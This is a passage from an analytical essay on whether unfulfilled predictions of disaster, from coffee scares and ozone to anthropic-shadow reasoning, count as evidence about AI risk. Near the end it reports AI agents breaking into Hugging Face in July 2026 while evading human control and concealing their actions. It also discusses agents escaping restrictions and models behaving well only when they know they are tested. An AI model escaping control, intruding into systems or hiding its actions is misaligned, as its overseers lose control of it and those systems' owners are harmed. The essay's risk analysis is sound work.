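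Alexander calls the man's reasoning the generalized anti-caution argument. The friend had warned that some dose could have a bad outcome, and that it might be the next one. The man's survival after each dose does not make that warning a failed prediction.

A numerical example shows where the man went wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and that otherwise the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 milligrams. At the start, the chance that 500 milligrams will kill him is 12.5%. Surviving that dose is evidence that the drug is harmless, and it lowers the chance that the drug is dangerous from 50% to about 43%. But the chance that 1,000 milligrams will kill him is now about 14%, slightly more than the combined risk of all the doses he has already taken.

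AI resembles the drug to the extent that each generation of models has abilities the previous ones lacked. Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack that would have been far beyond GPT-2, so GPT-2's harmlessness was no guide to the risk from Mythos. Election deepfakes fit this analogy less well. AI advertising grew enormously between the 2024 elections and the 2026 midterms, but no one found a dramatic effect, so the fear of deepfakes deserves a substantial discount.

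In the story, the man also has no good reason to take the drug. If it cured a disease, never increasing the dose could kill him too. A friend who objects to every dose should therefore be able to say what test would reassure him. The pause letter called for proof that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but left others to work out what would count as proof.

In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Alexander responds to people who recall old scares about coffee and conclude that fears about AI are just as empty. He answers that people have also worried about things that did happen, and a single example cannot show which group AI belongs to. A list as long as Landau-Taylor's is better evidence than one story about coffee, but only if its compiler also looks for warnings that came true.

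### Waiting for a clear sign

Officials could accept all of this and still choose to wait for better evidence. Yudkowsky argued against waiting in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which is about the arrival of AGI, not whether AGI would be dangerous.

He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

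Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent signal, that each sign will be open to dispute, and that experts will keep disagreeing until very near the end.

Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which experts misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped build the first airplane two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and within three years he was overseeing one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they suit his argument, as Bailey chose his, but he concedes that people who said "fifty years" decades earlier were right. He argues that not knowing how to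 build something feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty, so the feeling is poor evidence of how long it will take.

He also argues that progress depends on the people who know most, and that outsiders can't see what those people see. Sacks conceded a similar point in September 2026, when he told the companies he did not see what they saw in the lab.

Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two of them answered, and one doubted that a program would reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test made of pronoun puzzles. GPT-2 set a record of 70.7% on the test in February 2019, apparently after the two years had run out. Yudkowsky wrote that an unexpected breakthrough soon after the panel might have made that researcher nervous, but the forecast seems to have held. At least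 one expert could therefore forecast the answer to a specific question two years ahead.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms, two ideas that people often merge. A warning shot is an alarming event, such as an AI trying to escape from a laboratory, while a fire alarm is a milestone that everyone has agreed to treat as a sign that AGI is near. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm. Within weeks of developers reaching gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025, however, Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "proven wrong". This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that experts and officials would disagree about what a milestone meant.

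Readers of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) found weaknesses in its argument. On MetaFilter, one objected that AI had the opposite history, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. On LessWrong, another accepted that a secret project might be further along than anyone knew, but thought the argument was not probabilistic enough. If signs of progress are even slightly more likely when AGI is near, their absence is some evidence that AGI is not near.

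The essay therefore gives a good reason not to wait for universal agreement, but it does not show that AGI is close. Waiting may also work better for some dangers than for others. After Claude Mythos appeared, Bessent and Powell called in the heads of the big banks, which was close to an alarm about cyberattacks.

Yudkowsky and Landau-Taylor both think surveys of when experts expect superhuman AI are close to worthless. Landau-Taylor concludes that the public should wait for a complete argument before believing in an apocalypse, while Yudkowsky concludes that people should prepare now, as they would if astronomers saw an alien ship that would arrive in thirty years. They disagree about what people should do when nobody can estimate the date, and no record of earlier forecasts can settle that.

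### Warnings that prevented the harm

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to restrict the gases, and the layer has since begun to recover. Its survival doesn't show that Molina and Rowland were wrong.

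The Y2K problem is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only minor failures occurred at the new year. Programmers had found and fixed real faults. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also escaped serious trouble. They may have benefited from repairs that software makers had made elsewhere, or much of the spending may have been unnecessary.

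When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have prevented it, or there may never have been a real danger. The outcome alone cannot show which. The evidence that people averted a real danger is convincing for ozone depletion, because scientists understood the chemistry and could measure the damage before governments acted. It is less convincing for Y2K, because places that took fewer precautions did about as well.

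Some AI warnings allow the same comparison. No leading company paused in 2023, so nobody can credit the pause letter with preventing a disaster. There was little known misuse of the full GPT-2 after its release, so withholding it had probably prevented little. Safeguards also can't explain why no biological attack has been publicly traced to Llama 2, since versions without them were available almost from the start.

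No comparison yet exists of the strongest models of 2026 with and without safeguards, because their developers keep the safeguards on. If the safeguards have prevented harm, the evidence will come from open models of similar ability, and by then it may be too late to use it. People who credit precautions with success should say where they would expect to see harm without them. Otherwise they could count any year without harm as evidence that the precautions worked.

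### Predictions that nobody could live to confirm

If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be alive to record it. Every extinction forecast that people can look back on has therefore failed or is still pending, and this would be true whether the danger had been negligible or large. Some people conclude that the record of failed extinction predictions proves nothing.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is the best-known mathematical version of this idea. It mainly covers natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and volcanic super-eruptions. Suppose a super-eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 identical planets, 50 would have no eruption and 5 would have one that their inhabitants survive. That leaves 55 planets with living observers, and only 5 of them, or 9%, have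 an eruption in their past. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' history suggests.

The deadlier the event, the larger this gap becomes. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues wrote that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". A well-known argument holds that particle colliders are safe because natural cosmic rays strike the Earth and Moon with more energy than any collider, and both have survived for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues criticized this argument because nobody would be here to make it if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

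The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that long survival is itself good evidence of a low rate of fatal events. He compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on the diet learns nothing about it from the fact that none died young. But if the researcher had picked the same people at random in their youth, and all had lived to 100, the diet would look very healthy. Thomas thinks it is a mistake to assume, without checking, that humanity is like the first group.

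Extending the eruption example shows how his argument works. Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years each and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

- On planets with the higher rate that survive all eleven periods, one eruption is a typical history. Considered alone, finding one eruption favors the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues emphasized this effect.
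- But such planets rarely survive that long. The chance is about 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one, so survival favors the lower rate by about 280 to 1.
- Together, the two facts favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1. This is exactly the answer people would get from the number of eruptions alone, as if they were judging a coin by counting heads.

Thomas imagines an observer on Mars, whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She could have seen humanity die out, so she could clearly treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same information about the eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same conclusion. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argued that the simple estimate is probably fine, though its author worried about disagreeing with so many smart people.

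Thomas acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. If he is right, people who predict AI doom cannot dismiss the years without an AI catastrophe on the grounds that nobody would have survived to observe one. Those years are still modest evidence, and the weight calculated earlier needs no reduction.

Policymakers gain little from his argument, however, because he assumes a constant rate and a very long record, and AI has neither. He writes that people have little evidence about catastrophes that new technology might cause. Ćirković and colleagues also say that the distant past generally reveals little about dangers that humans create. Whichever side is right about volcanoes, AI's record is weak evidence mainly because it is short and the technology keeps changing.

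### What smaller incidents can show

People who study rare disasters often learn more from smaller events of the same kind. Geologists, for example, can count small impact craters to estimate how often larger ones should occur. Ćirković and colleagues accept this method but note that nobody knows at what size the extrapolation should begin, and that an average over long periods may hide changes in the rate. They also recommend evidence from elsewhere, such as other bodies in the solar system, where a large impact would not have eliminated the observers.

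Skeptics can also cite smaller events. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere in 2017 and cleared much faster than nuclear winter models had predicted. This is far better evidence against nuclear winter than the absence of a nuclear war, because it tests one of the steps required for nuclear winter to happen.

For AI, the relevant steps include evading human control, gaining access to other computers and concealing what was done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something of each kind when they broke into Hugging Face. If such an incident is three times as likely when AI is on course to cause a catastrophe as when it is not, it would raise a person's probability that AI is on that course from 10% to 25%. In the earlier example, all the quiet years before 2026 had lowered that probability by only 0.2 percentage points.

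The factor of three is invented for illustration. A skeptic could argue for something close to 1, because agents in a cybersecurity test are told to break into things and careless developers will have accidents with any new technology. Small failures can also make large ones less likely if people learn from them, as OpenAI may have done when it paused some of its training afterward. A doomer could instead object that the most dangerous system would cause no visible incidents beforehand.

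That last objection would make the theory untestable again, so doomers should use it sparingly. Both sides could instead predict how often agents will escape their restrictions as models improve, with the number of agents and the test conditions held constant. Sacks would have much better evidence for his view if stronger models escaped less often, and independent testers could rule out that the models behaved well only because they knew about the test, than he would from any number of years without a catastrophe from weaker models.
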